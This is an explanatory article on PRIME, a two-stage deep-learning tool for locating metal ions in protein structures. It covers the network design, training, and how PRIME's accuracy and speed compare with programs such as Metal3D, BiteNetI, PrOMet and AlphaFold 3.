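One reason to use many layers is that a small filter covers only a small region. If every filter is three voxels wide, a value in the first layer depends on three voxels along each axis, a value in the second layer depends on five, and a value in layer *n* depends on 2*n* + 1. It therefore takes eight layers to cover a grid 16 voxels wide. Metal3D avoids needing so many layers by using one very large filter. Stacking small filters is the usual alternative, and it also lets the network build complex patterns from simpler ones.

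Deep networks used to be difficult to train. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared ordinary image-recognition networks of different depths and found that the deeper ones could be worse. The error on a standard set of photographs was 27.9% with 18 layers and 28.5% with 34. The deeper network also made more errors on the photographs it had been trained on, so the problem was not that it had memorised its training data. In theory it should have been at least as good, because its extra layers could have passed their input on unchanged, but training did not find even this simple solution.

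He and colleagues solved the problem by adding shortcuts. They divided the network into blocks of two or three layers and added each block's input to its output:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

Here *x* is the input and *F*(*x*) is what the layers in the block calculate. The layers now have to learn only the difference between the input and the desired output, called the "residual". To pass the input on unchanged, a block only needs to make *F*(*x*) zero, which is easy to learn. The shortcuts add no weights to the network. With them, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%, and He and colleagues then trained networks of 152 layers.

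In a three-dimensional version, *x* is a block of space with several numbers for each voxel, and each block of layers corrects those numbers a little. At the end, PRIME-probe produces a probability that the metal binds and a position for it. Kozlovskii and Popov trained BiteNet<sub>I</sub> to produce the same two results, and their method shows how one network can learn both. The training software tries to minimise a quantity called the loss. Without some additional weighting terms, the loss for one kind of ion in one cell of the grid is

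loss = −*s* ln *p* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*) + 5*s* *d*²

where *s* is 1 if the cell really contains the ion and 0 if not, *p* is the predicted probability, and *d* is the distance between the predicted and real positions. The first two terms are small when the probability is right. The last term penalises errors in position, but it disappears when *s* is 0, since an absent ion has no position to predict.

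The second network can also make up for mistakes in the first. PRIME-seq missed histidine 56 in the invented protein, but the residue's nitrogen is still in the structure, about 2 Å from the zinc. PRIME-probe takes in all the atoms near a probe, including those of residues with low scores, so it can detect the complete site and move the predicted position from the average of three atoms towards the true centre of the four.

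### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A deep network has many weights to set, but known metal sites provide few examples, and those are repetitive. Kozlovskii and Popov collected 5,203 zinc sites from high-resolution structures, but many were near-copies. The sites fell into only 517 groups, one of which contained 480 sites.

Xu and Onoda therefore trained PRIME-probe in two stages. They first pre-trained it on about 17,000 protein structures, after removing redundant entries. This stage was self-supervised, which means that the answers the model learns to predict come from the data themselves, as they do for a protein language model.

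Hokkaido University does not specify what PRIME-probe had to predict during pre-training. A common choice is to remove one residue from a structure and have the network predict from the surrounding atoms which of the 20 amino acids was there. In *Rapid protein stability prediction using deep learning representations* (2023), Blaabjerg, Kassem and colleagues trained a three-dimensional convolutional network on this task, then used its internal values as input for a smaller network that predicts how a mutation changes a protein's stability. On ten proteins excluded from training, its predictions correlated at 0.82 with the results of Rosetta, a much slower program that calculates the energies of protein structures.

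MutComputeX is closer to PRIME-probe in design. *A systematic evaluation of the language-of-viral-escape model using multiple machine learning frameworks* describes it as a three-dimensional residual network that learned to predict missing residues. Its developers cut about 2.57 million residue surroundings out of 22,584 protein chains, or about 114 per chain (*Biosensor and machine learning-aided engineering of an amaryllidaceae enzyme*). They gave priority to residues within 5 Å of something other than protein, so the surroundings of bound molecules and ions were well represented. At the same rate, PRIME's 17,000 structures would supply about 1.9 million examples, several hundred times the number of zinc sites that Kozlovskii and Popov collected.

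Such training could help with metals for the same reason that predicting hidden residues helps a language model represent zinc fingers. A network that can predict a missing cysteine from three others pointing towards the same empty spot has already learned part of what a zinc site looks like.

The second stage is fine-tuning, which continues training from the pre-trained weights on the target task. Xu and Onoda fine-tuned PRIME-probe on probes from PRIME's own probe generator. This choice is sensible because the network then trains on the kinds of points it will be given in use. Random points would mostly lie far from any plausible site and be easy to reject. The probe generator also produces harder cases, such as the probe beside histidine 90.

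Hokkaido University reports that pre-training on structures was essential for the improvement in accuracy, based on an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method and measures the effect. Neither release gives a figure. The preprint, *Probe-Based Identification of Metal-Binding Sites Using Deep Learning Representations*, states in its abstract that pre-trained structure models "significantly enhance" the accuracy. That could mean compared with an untrained network of the same design, or compared with no structure network at all. Only the first comparison would measure the benefit of pre-training itself. It is plausible that pre-training helps, given how few metal sites are available, but the size of the effect is unclear.

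### Why each probe needs several orientations

The server runs PRIME-probe on each probe several times, turning the protein to a different orientation each time. Onoda Lab reports that three orientations are enough to match the recall in the journal article and that a fourth and fifth add nothing.

Rotating a protein does not change its chemistry, but it changes what an ordinary voxel network computes. Suppose a filter applied to the positions of sulfur atoms has a weight of 1 for the voxel to the right of its centre and 0 for all the others. If a sulfur lies one voxel to the right of a point, the filter's output there is 1. If a quarter turn then moves the sulfur above the point, the output becomes 0, and the network needs another filter to detect the same arrangement. Rotations by other angles also spread each atom over different voxels. The directions of the axes in a structure file are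 largely arbitrary, so a site may appear in an orientation absent from the training data.

Developers usually deal with this by training on rotated copies. The review *Structure-based drug design with geometric deep learning* (2022) gives the example of KDEEP, which predicts how strongly small molecules bind to proteins and was trained on structures rotated in steps of 90°. These steps give only 24 orientations, and most possible orientations lie between them. Random angles cover more possibilities, but *Hierarchical, rotation-equivariant neural networks to select structural models of protein complexes* (2020) describes training on them as an imperfect solution that makes the task harder to learn. One reason is that small parts of a structure can turn relative to one another. For example, two sites may each contain a pair of histidines but differ in the angle between the rings, so rotating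 one whole site will not make it match the other.

Because the training is imperfect, the same probe can get different scores in different orientations. Suppose a probe at a loosely bound site scores 0.41, 0.62 and 0.71 in three orientations. With a cutoff of 0.5, a program using only the first orientation would miss the site. The average of the three is 0.58, so averaging the scores would keep the site. Onoda Lab does not specify whether the server averages the scores. Its comparison covers only recall, so it doesn't show whether three orientations are enough to match the published precision.

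BiteNet<sub>I</sub> takes about 0.31 seconds per orientation, so its 50 orientations take about 16 seconds per structure. PRIME clearly benefits from needing only three orientations, although the two programs are not directly comparable because BiteNet<sub>I</sub> processes a much larger region in each run.

The server uses a fixed set of orientations, so submitting the same file twice gives the same sites. Advanced users can generate a different set by changing a number called the seed. However, if two files contain the same structure turned to different angles, the fixed rotations will produce different views of it, and borderline sites could get different scores. Turning every structure to a standard position first would avoid this, but Onoda Lab does not mention such a step.

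Programs that centre their grid on a residue can define a standard orientation fairly easily. *Efficacious human metapneumovirus vaccine based on AI-guided engineering* rotated each grid so that the bond between two particular carbon atoms of the central residue lay along the grid's diagonal, and used the neighbouring backbone atoms to fix the remaining rotation. This method does not apply directly to a probe, which is a point in space with no bonds to align.

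Another solution is to build rotation into the network. In an equivariant network, rotating the input rotates the internal results to match, so the final score stays the same. *3D Steerable CNNs* (2018) achieved this for voxel grids by restricting the filters to combinations of patterns whose behaviour under rotation is known. Its network correctly predicted an amino acid from its surroundings 58% of the time, compared with 50% for an ordinary voxel network with nearly twice as many weights. A more recent example is *HERMES*, which is also pre-trained on missing residues and can then be fine-tuned for other tasks. PRIME's need for several orientations suggests that its network is not equivariant. The results for steerable filters suggest that an equivariant version might do better, but this would need to be tested on metal sites.

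### From probes to sites

After PRIME-probe scores the probes, several usually point to the same ion. In the invented protein, the results might be as follows.

| Probe | Distance from the zinc at the start | Probability | Distance of the predicted position from the zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of cysteines 31 and 34 and histidine 52 | 0.74 Å | 0.95 | 0.2 Å |
| Midway between cysteine 31 and histidine 52 | 1.25 Å | 0.90 | 0.3 Å |
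| Midway between cysteine 34 and histidine 52 | 1.25 Å | 0.88 | 0.3 Å |
| Midway between the two cysteines | 1.33 Å | 0.84 | 0.4 Å |
| Beside histidine 90 | No zinc nearby | 0.08 | None |

PRIME first removes candidates with low probabilities, which eliminates the probe beside histidine 90. It then groups the remaining positions by distance. The four predictions are within 0.7 Å of one another, and the server by default merges predictions within 3.0 Å, so the final result is one zinc ion, close to the real one.

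Hokkaido University says PRIME uses spatial clustering to merge predictions but does not explain how PRIME calculates the final position of each cluster. Other methods do this in different ways. Metal3D takes an average weighted by probability, while BiteNet<sub>I</sub> keeps the most probable position and deletes any others of the same kind within 4 Å.

If the merging distance is too short, one ion may appear as several sites, and the extra ones can count as false positives, but if it is too long, two real ions are merged into one. For example, Metal3D's default distance of 7 Å merges the two zinc ions of NDM-1, which are 4.0 Å apart. PRIME's distance of 3.0 Å should keep them separate as long as each predicted position is within 0.5 Å of the real ion. Onoda Lab recommends a smaller value for ion channels, where sites can be even closer together.

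### Testing the idea of narrowing the search first

PRIME is based on the assumption that using one model to find promising places and another to assess them works better than searching the whole protein with a single network. The releases do not describe an experiment that tests this. Park, Seok and Park (October 2026) ran such an experiment on PrOMet, their own two-stage program. PrOMet is separate from PRIME, and both of its stages use the protein's structure.

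PrOMet begins with points on the protein's surface, at least 0.6 Å apart. It first discards most of them with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to a point. The tests can use information including the number of nitrogen, oxygen and sulfur atoms within several distances between 2.5 and 3.5 Å, the distance to the nearest backbone atom, and the types of residue slightly further away.

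The second stage is a graph network that treats protein atoms and the surviving points as nodes and connects each node to its 16 nearest neighbours. It scores every point and predicts the type of metal. The network is equivariant, so it does not need several orientations. In training, Park and colleagues gave each point a target value that falls with its distance *d* from the nearest ion:

target = exp(−*d*²/5.77 Å²)

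The target is 1 at the ion itself and 0.5 at a distance of 2 Å, so a point that is slightly off still counts as mostly right. In the invented protein, the best probe would have a target of 0.91, and the probe midway between the cysteines would have a target of 0.74. The program then groups neighbouring high-scoring points and places the ion at their weighted average.

On the test proteins, the first stage kept only 2.76% of the points, but 98.8% of the metal sites still had at least one point within 2 Å of the ion. Pruning reduced the number of wrong points for every right one from 1,224 to 37. By these figures, it also removed roughly a tenth of the right points. This did little harm, because most sites have several right points and the second stage needs only some of them.

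Park and colleagues then removed the first stage and ran the graph network on all the points. Their main measure was the PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the probability cutoff changes. A perfect program has a PR-AUC of 1.

| Version of PrOMet | Precision | Recall | F1 | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 0.656 | 0.800 | 0.721 | 0.739 |
| Without pruning | 0.078 | 0.814 | 0.142 | 0.386 |
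| Without pruning, network retrained on all points | 0.435 | 0.134 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

Removing pruning raised recall very slightly but sharply reduced precision. The program went from about one false prediction for every two correct ones to about 12 for every correct one. When there are so many wrong points to begin with, a network can reject nearly all of them and still accept more wrong points than there are real sites.

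This comparison was arguably unfair to the graph network, which had been trained only on points that survived pruning and so had never learned to reject the rest. Park and colleagues therefore retrained it on all the points. Its PR-AUC was even worse, and it now missed most of the sites. With more than a thousand wrong points for every right one, a network can reduce its training loss substantially by giving almost every point a low probability. Pruning therefore improved PrOMet's accuracy as well as its speed.

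Pruning can also remove too many points. When Park and colleagues replaced the random forest with a small neural network, it kept only 0.06% of the points, and most of those were right. But it left 15.5% of the sites with no point nearby, compared with 1.2% for the random forest. The second stage could not have recovered those sites.

These results support the general idea behind PRIME, but the figures do not apply to PRIME itself. PrOMet's first stage can count the donor atoms around each point, while PRIME-seq works from the sequence. A sequence model may have more trouble with sites made mostly of backbone oxygens, and the releases do not report what share of real sites get a probe. The test proteins for PrOMet were also relatively favourable. Park and colleagues left out sodium, and for the other metals they kept only sites with at least three donor atoms within 3 Å of the ion. Many of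 the loosely bound ions that PRIME is meant to find would not have met this requirement.

The experiment also doesn't prove that every accurate program needs two stages. The retrained graph network may have failed mainly because the numbers of right and wrong points were so unequal, which can be addressed in other ways, such as Metal3D's balanced training set. BiteNet<sub>I</sub>, which Kozlovskii and Popov trained only on regions containing at least one ion, searches a structure in a single stage.

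## How accurate PRIME is, and against what

In its Japanese release, Hokkaido University says PRIME achieved higher accuracy, precision and recall than existing methods on 14 metal ions. It names four of these methods (BioMetAll, Metal3D, LMetalSite and M-Ionic) and indicates there were others. The evidence is a precision–recall plot with one point for each program and ion, and the text gives no scores. The abstract of the preprint, *Probe-Based Identification of Metal-Binding Sites Using Deep Learning Representations*, makes the claim specifically for zinc, calcium, potassium and sodium.

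Three of the four named programs, Metal3D, LMetalSite and M-Ionic, do not cover sodium or potassium, so outperforming them on those two of the 14 ions would not be much of an achievement. AllMetal3D would be a harder test because it has a class for alkali metals. Hokkaido University mentions it as an earlier method but does not name it among those PRIME outperformed.

LMetalSite and M-Ionic also predict residues, not positions, so comparing them with PRIME requires converting one kind of result into the other. To compare M-Ionic with their own program, PrOMet, Park and colleagues converted M-Ionic's predicted residues into a position by averaging the coordinates of the atoms likely to bind the metal. They warned that this puts M-Ionic at a disadvantage because it was not designed to predict positions. Kozlovskii and Popov did the opposite with Metal3D, converting its predicted positions into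 residues. Hokkaido University does not explain which conversion Xu and Onoda used.

### The score on the server page

On the PRIME server page, Onoda Lab reports a recall of 0.88 for zinc on a test set of 267 protein chains. Recall is 0.78 for the 4% of ions whose site includes residues from a neighbouring chain. The server runs the published networks with the same weights and training split, so the test set is probably the one from the journal article. Onoda Lab does not give the precision, the distance cutoff or any scores for the other 13 ions.

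Recall is not very informative without precision. Kozlovskii and Popov (2026), in *Supplementary Information for Multivalent ion binding site identification with structure-based deep learning*, list the scores of several programs on the same 132 zinc sites, and give those of Metal3D and their own program, BiteNet<sub>I</sub>, at three thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1, BiteNet<sub>I</sub> also has a recall of 0.88, but it makes 191 false predictions along with its 116 correct ones, so its precision is only 0.38.

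| Threshold | Metal3D precision | Metal3D recall | BiteNet<sub>I</sub> precision | BiteNet<sub>I</sub> recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

This also affects how to read Hokkaido University's plot. If it shows each program at a single threshold, the position of each point depends largely on the threshold chosen. For example, raising the threshold of MIB, an older template program, from 1.25 to 1.9 increases its precision from 0.31 to 0.93 and lowers its recall from 0.54 to 0.31. A fair comparison would show each program's whole curve, or at least its best point.

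### Why scores from different tests do not line up

Many recent comparisons include Metal3D, so it is a good example of how much a score depends on the test. Every row below is for Metal3D.

| Evaluators | Test data | What counted as correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlovskii and Popov | 132 zinc sites from Metal3D's own test set | Within 5 Å of the ion | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| *PinMyMetal*, early preprint | 189 sites from the same test set | Not stated | 0.62 | 0.41 |
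| Park and colleagues | Sites for several metals in recent PDB structures | Within 2 Å of the ion | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Ciofalo and colleagues | 840 zinc sites in 412 structures determined without the metal | At least all but one of the binding residues | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Ciofalo and colleagues | AlphaFold models of 67 yeast proteins | A site that at least two programs predicted | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The first two rows use the same proteins but different lists of sites. Kozlovskii and Popov followed the rules of Metal3D's developers, which exclude zinc ions that have fewer than two protein residues within 2.8 Å or an occupancy of 0.5 or less. Occupancy is the share of the protein copies in a crystal that hold the ion. The preprint's list has 57 more sites, many of which are probably weak ones that these rules would exclude.

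The extra sites cannot explain the whole difference. Metal3D found 90 of the 132 sites in Kozlovskii and Popov's test. Even if it had missed all 57 extra sites, its recall would have been 90/189, or 0.48, still above the preprint's 0.41. A stricter threshold would explain the rest, since at 0.75 Metal3D found 75 sites in Kozlovskii and Popov's test, close to the preprint's 78. But it made only 8 false predictions at that threshold, compared with 47 in the preprint, so the evaluators probably also counted false predictions differently. The preprint's comparison is also weakened by scoring Metal3D against 189 sites but PinMyMetal against 205. PinMyMetal has since appeared in a journal, and the published figures may differ.

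Park and colleagues used a stricter distance cutoff, but this made little difference to Metal3D. Relaxing the cutoff from 2 Å to 5 Å raised the number of sites it located correctly only from 2,017 to 2,072. The choice of metals mattered much more. Metal3D reached an F1 of 0.82 on zinc alone at its best threshold. Its F1 across all the metals, calculated from its precision and recall, was only 0.50, though that was at a fixed threshold.

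Metal3D's low precision in this test may also be partly due to Park and colleagues' rule that a real site needs at least three donor atoms, since a prediction at a genuine but weaker site could count as false. Metal3D's recall is uncertain too. Park and colleagues report that PrOMet located 2,340 sites, a recall of 80.0%, and that Metal3D located 2,017, a recall of 75.8%. If both programs were tested on the same sites, Metal3D's recall would be 69%, so the two may not have run on exactly the same structures.

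Ciofalo and colleagues' first test used structures without the metal, which are harder because the side chains are often out of place. The result also depends on how evaluators treat repeated predictions of one site. In *Master of Metals2*, Laveglia, Ciofalo and colleagues (2026) reused the same structures and number of Metal3D predictions but gave no credit for repeats, which lowered Metal3D's precision from 54.1% to 48.9%.

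Ciofalo and colleagues had no experimental structures of the yeast proteins to compare with, so they relied on agreement between four programs, including Metal3D. A correct prediction that only Metal3D made would therefore have counted as an error.

Scores can vary between benchmarks even when the evaluators, the metal and the scoring method stay the same. Kozlovskii and Popov converted Metal3D's zinc predictions into residues on two standard benchmarks. Metal3D's MCC was 0.74 on MIonSite and 0.49 on IonCom.

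PRIME's zinc recall of 0.88 is higher than any of Metal3D's in the table. But Metal3D's zinc recall varies from 0.30 to 0.81 across tests, and PRIME's figure comes from a different test, so the figures do not show which program is better or by how much.

### Overlap between training and test proteins

A program may score well on proteins like those in its training data partly because it has memorised them, and could do much worse on new ones. This is a serious risk with the PDB, which contains many structures of the same proteins and their close relatives. If developers split the structures at random into training and test sets, many test proteins would have a near-copy in the training set.

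Developers usually keep similar proteins from appearing in both the training and test sets by using sequence identity, the share of amino acids that match when software lines up two sequences. They group sequences that are at least 30% identical and put each group entirely in one set. Park and colleagues also split their data by date. They took training structures from before 2019 and test structures from after March 2021, then removed any test structure that fell into the same group as a training structure.

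The 30% rule does not catch every relative, such as the enzyme ZDHHC23, whose zinc site AlphaFill missed. Laveglia and colleagues therefore added a second check when they tested their zinc predictor, MoM2. They compared the three-dimensional structures of the training and test proteins and removed 60 chains that were too similar, roughly one in six of the test proteins that had passed the sequence check. This left 312 structures.

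Kozlovskii and Popov split the data for BiteNet<sub>I</sub> mainly by structure. They allowed sequences up to 90% identical, but no test protein could have a TM-score above 0.5 with a training protein. (The TM-score measures how well two folds match, and 1 is a perfect match.) They also separated proteins whose binding sites were too similar.

Pre-training data can also overlap with the test proteins. Kozlovskii and Popov point out that the language models behind LMetalSite and M-Ionic may have been trained on the sequences of benchmark proteins. The same may be true of PRIME-seq. This is less serious than an overlap in the metal data, because the language model has seen the sequence but not where the metal binds. The structures used to pre-train PRIME-probe may also include relatives of the test proteins, because Hokkaido University does not say whether Xu and Onoda removed them. Neither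 release explains how PRIME's metal data was divided into training and test sets.

### BiteNet<sub>I</sub>, PrOMet and MoM2 on their own tests

Kozlovskii and Popov compared BiteNet<sub>I</sub> with Metal3D on Metal3D's own test set, which partly overlapped with BiteNet<sub>I</sub>'s training data. They therefore repeated the comparison after removing every protein that was at least 30% identical to a BiteNet<sub>I</sub> training protein or had a TM-score of at least 0.5 with one. This left 51 zinc sites. At a threshold of 0.5, BiteNet<sub>I</sub> found 47 of them with 13 false predictions (F1 score 0.85), and Metal3D found 35 with 14 false predictions (F1 score 0.70).

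BiteNet<sub>I</sub> still led when each program used its best threshold, scoring 0.91 to 0.77, so its lead does not depend on the threshold. The lead also does not seem to come from memorised proteins, because BiteNet<sub>I</sub>'s F1 was lower (0.80) on the full set of 132 sites, which included the overlapping proteins. The main weakness is that the test is small, and the difference in recall amounts to 12 sites.

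IonCom is a much larger benchmark and includes loosely bound ions. The table shows Kozlovskii and Popov's results for predicting binding residues, measured by MCC.

| Ion (number of structures) | BiteNet<sub>I</sub> | AllMetal3D | LMetalSite | M-Ionic | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc (142) | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Manganese (379) | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Magnesium (103) | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
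| Calcium (179) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Sodium (78) | 0.49 | 0.31 | Not covered | Not covered | 0.54 |
| Potassium (53) | 0.53 | 0.36 | Not covered | Not covered | 0.66 |

Kozlovskii and Popov report that BiteNet<sub>I</sub> did better than LMetalSite on average across the four metals both cover, with an MCC of 0.669 against 0.661. That lead comes entirely from calcium, and LMetalSite scored higher on the other three metals. They trained BiteNet<sub>I</sub> on IonCom's training data for this test, and the version trained on their general dataset scored lower on zinc, at 0.74. However, LMetalSite's training data may have included some of the test proteins.

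LMetalSite predicts zinc sites well even though it uses only the sequence, so PRIME's reported lead over it would be impressive if the comparison was fair. The lead would have to be fairly large to be convincing, because differences in evaluation alone can change the MCC by 0.05. On the MIonSite benchmark, LMetalSite's published MCC for zinc is 0.84, but Kozlovskii and Popov got 0.79 when they ran the program themselves.

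The results for sodium and potassium show how much earlier methods could be improved on the ions PRIME is supposed to handle well. Kozlovskii and Popov describe BiteNet<sub>I</sub> as two to three times as accurate as most other methods on calcium, sodium and potassium. This holds for the older programs they tested, but BiteNet<sub>I</sub>'s MCC is only about 1.3 to 1.6 times AllMetal3D's. Xu and Onoda's claim about PRIME on the same ions may likewise depend heavily on which programs they compared it with.

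In Park and colleagues' test, PrOMet had a recall of 80.0% and a precision of 65.0% within 2 Å. Its recall was slightly higher than Metal3D's, and its precision was much higher. PrOMet also identified binding residues better than M-Ionic, with a PR-AUC of 0.791 against 0.617.

On zinc alone, though, PrOMet was barely ahead of Metal3D, with a best F1 of 0.83 against 0.82. Park and colleagues attribute most of PrOMet's overall lead to training on more metals. When they trained it only on zinc, its PR-AUC fell by 0.39 for calcium and 0.27 for magnesium but stayed reasonable for zinc, manganese, iron and copper. PrOMet found more sites than Metal3D, but Metal3D placed the ions it correctly predicted slightly more accurately, with a median error of 0.48 Å against 0.62 Å.

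Laveglia and colleagues tested MoM2 on the 412 structures without metal, where it had an F1 of 55.7%, compared with 49.2% for its predecessor MoM, 37.1% for Metal3D and 13.7% for BioMetAll. The test is not fully independent, because the same research group built MoM, MoM2 and the benchmark. Laveglia and colleagues removed relatives of the training proteins from their other test set, but they do not describe doing so for these 412 structures, so some of MoM2's training proteins may be the metal-bound forms of proteins in the benchmark.

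### Comparisons with AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is hard to compare fairly with programs that only predict metal sites. Kozlovskii and Popov used it to generate five structures of each protein from its sequence and one copy of the correct ion, then used these structures to score the residues.

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that BiteNet<sub>I</sub> receives a structure, while AlphaFold 3 has to predict one, so the two perform different tasks. The reviewer also said AlphaFold 3 had probably trained on some of the benchmark proteins, and asked the researchers to either test on newer structures or stop claiming definite superiority. Another reviewer argued that beating a program not designed for the task could not replace tests against specialised programs, and asked for a comparison with Metal3D.

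Kozlovskii and Popov agreed with the objection about AlphaFold 3 but said they could not separate the proteins by date because the exact training data and cutoff were not public. Instead, they described the comparison as illustrative, withdrew a statement that BiteNet<sub>I</sub> was about 36 times faster, and added the test on Metal3D's zinc sites. In the published article, they warn readers not to treat the comparison as a fair contest. They told the reviewers they had dropped the claim that BiteNet<sub>I</sub> "surpasses" AlphaFold 3, but it remains in the article's introduction.

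The article reports that BiteNet<sub>I</sub> clearly improves on AlphaFold 3 for potassium, but its results do not fully support this. AlphaFold 3 did better on IonCom's 53 potassium structures, and BiteNet<sub>I</sub> led only on MIonSite's three. AlphaFold 3's results may benefit from test proteins that were in its training data.

Park and colleagues separated the proteins by date. They took 30 September 2021 as the cutoff for AlphaFold 3's training structures and tested AlphaFold 3 on 82 proteins, each with a single metal site, from structures released after 13 January 2023. PrOMet worked from AlphaFold 3's predicted structures, so it did not have the advantage of an experimental structure.

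In this test, neither program's input identified the correct metal. Park and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 with seven metals together, then with each one separately. In both cases, its most confident prediction had the right site and metal for 23% of the proteins, compared with 45% for PrOMet's top prediction.

For each protein, one of the seven AlphaFold 3 runs used the correct metal, and in 51% of the proteins that run placed it in the right site. AlphaFold 3 therefore often found the site when given the right metal, but its confidence scores were a poor guide to which of the seven metals was right. The test was small, with only four proteins with potassium, three with copper and none with sodium.

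### No outside test of PRIME so far

None of these three groups tested PRIME, although their papers appeared between March and October 2026, after the PRIME preprint. Hokkaido University does not list BiteNet<sub>I</sub>, PrOMet or MoM2 among the programs PRIME outperformed. As of early December 2026, no other research group appears to have published an independent test of PRIME.

PRIME, BiteNet<sub>I</sub>, PrOMet and MoM2 all reportedly outperformed Metal3D, but on different proteins, so these results do not help to rank them. The size of PRIME's lead over Metal3D is also not in the releases. An outside group could rank the programs by running them all on the same recent structures, after removing proteins similar to any of their training data. Onoda Lab's public server makes such a test practical.

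## How fast PRIME is, and what the public server accepts

PRIME takes an average of 10.7 seconds per protein, according to Hokkaido University, compared with about 70 to 137 seconds for earlier programs that use a protein's structure. That makes PRIME about 6.5 to 13 times as fast, which the university rounds to ten. Elsewhere in the Japanese release, the university says the older programs take one to three minutes, probably a looser rounding of the same measurements.

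In its English release, Hokkaido University calls PRIME about ten times faster than "current approaches" without saying that the measurement covers only programs that use a structure. Programs that use the sequence alone are much faster than PRIME.

Neither release specifies the computer used, the size of the test proteins or the number of metals in each run. The Japanese release gives the time per protein in some places and per chain in others. If 10.7 seconds is the time for one chain, a protein with four chains would take about 43 seconds.

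The number of metals could affect search time even more, because PRIME has a separate version for each ion. If 10.7 seconds covers a search for one ion, searching for all 14 could take up to 150 seconds, longer than the slowest of the older programs. If it covers all 14, each ion takes less than 0.8 seconds on average. The time needed for each added ion may fall between these two figures, since the versions could share some of the work, such as computing the embeddings.

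The public server is faster. Onoda Lab reports that it typically takes under a second to search one structure for one ion, and a few seconds for all 14. The server is more than ten times as fast if the 10.7 seconds covered one ion, but only about 3.5 times as fast if it covered all 14 and "a few seconds" means three. The networks are unchanged but the implementation is new, so better software probably explains much of the gain. The server may also have a faster processor.

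The server's times are the better guide for someone using PRIME today, but they are rough typical values, and Onoda Lab does not compare them with other programs.

### Other fast programs

Kozlovskii and Popov measured averages of 0.08 seconds per protein for M-Ionic and 0.17 seconds for LMetalSite, both of which use only the sequence. PRIME takes 10.7 seconds, about 130 and 60 times as long. M-Ionic also scores all ten of its ions in one run. But like PRIME-seq, both programs only identify binding residues, so PRIME probably spends most of its running time placing the probes and examining the structure around them.

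Several recent programs that do use the structure also take only seconds.

| Program | Time per protein | Metals covered | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME, published version | 10.7 s | Number per run not given | Hokkaido University; computer not given |
| PRIME, public server | Under 1 s for one ion, a few seconds for 14 | 14 | Onoda Lab; computer not given |
| PrOMet | 1.53 s | 9 | Park and colleagues; one structure, RTX A5000 graphics processor |
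| SuperMetal | Under 10 s | Zinc | Lin and colleagues; proteins of up to about 2,000 residues, A100 graphics processor |
| BiteNet<sub>I</sub> | 16.0 s for 50 orientations | 11, plus 3 other ions | Kozlovskii and Popov; computer not given |
| AllMetal3D | 45.8 s | Several, partly in groups | Kozlovskii and Popov; computer not given |
| MoM2 | Under 1 minute | Zinc | Laveglia and colleagues; 100 proteins, RTX 4070 graphics processor |
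| BioMetAll | 4 minutes | Does not identify the metal | Laveglia and colleagues; same test as MoM2 |
| Metal3D | 13 minutes | Zinc | Laveglia and colleagues; same test as MoM2 |

These times come from different computers and different proteins, so the table cannot be used to rank the programs. For example, Metal3D averaged 13 minutes per protein in Laveglia and colleagues' tests, but Lin and colleagues measured only about 500 seconds (just over 8 minutes), even for unusually large proteins of close to 2,000 residues. If Hokkaido University's range includes Metal3D, the program took no more than about 137 seconds there, less than a fifth of Laveglia and colleagues' average.

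A tenfold speed advantage is therefore meaningful only if the programs ran on the same computer with the same proteins. Xu and Onoda may well have done this for the older programs, but the releases do not confirm it. PrOMet, SuperMetal and BiteNet<sub>I</sub> have no shared test with PRIME.

Protein size also strongly affects the averages. In Kozlovskii and Popov's test, AllMetal3D's times had a standard deviation of 189 seconds, four times the average. Because times can't be negative, a few very slow runs must have raised the average considerably. A test with fewer large proteins could have given a much lower average for the same program.

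Metal3D slows down on large proteins because it examines a separate box around each residue that might bind zinc. SuperMetal avoids much of this work by treating distant parts of the protein coarsely and considering individual atoms only near a candidate ion. Lin and colleagues found that it was about 60 times as fast as Metal3D on the largest proteins. They ran both programs on a single processor core with the same graphics processor, so this comparison is fairer than any between rows of the table. However, using one core could have disadvantaged Metal3D if it normally prepares several boxes at once.

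PRIME examines the structure only around its probes, so its running time may depend more on the number of promising residues than on the protein's length. A large protein with one zinc site might take only slightly longer than a small one. This is a guess, because Hokkaido University does not report how running time varies with protein size.

### Proteins without a known structure

PRIME's running time does not include obtaining a structure. For many natural proteins this hardly matters, because an AlphaFold model is already available to download. For a newly designed protein, or one from a newly sequenced microbe, the user may have to predict the structure first, which can take much longer than running PRIME.

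As a rough guide to speed, Park and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 took 126 seconds to predict the structure of one protein together with seven metals, on the same graphics processor that ran PrOMet in 1.53 seconds. They describe this as inference time, which normally excludes the preceding search for related sequences.

If predicting a structure takes 126 seconds, adding PRIME brings the total to about 137 seconds, while adding one of the older programs brings it to 196 to 263 seconds. Including structure prediction therefore reduces PRIME's speed advantage from 6.5–13 times to 1.4–1.9 times. A faster structure predictor such as ESMFold would restore some of that advantage.

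Using AlphaFold 3 to identify the metal as well takes even longer. Park and colleagues ran it separately for each of the seven metals, and each run took 139.6 seconds, or more than 16 minutes in total.

### Searching a whole proteome

Speed matters most for searching a proteome, the full set of proteins that an organism makes. The human genome encodes roughly 20,000 proteins, not counting variants. At 10.7 seconds each, PRIME would need

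20,000 × 10.7 s = 214,000 s, or about 2.5 days

on one machine running without a break. The next table repeats the calculation for other programs, assuming that every structure is already available.

| Program | Assumed time per protein | Time for 20,000 proteins |
|---|---|---|
| M-Ionic | 0.08 s | 27 minutes |
| LMetalSite | 0.17 s | 57 minutes |
| PRIME, server version, one ion | 1 s | 5.6 hours |
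| PrOMet | 1.53 s | 8.5 hours |
| PRIME, server version, 14 ions | 3 s | 17 hours |
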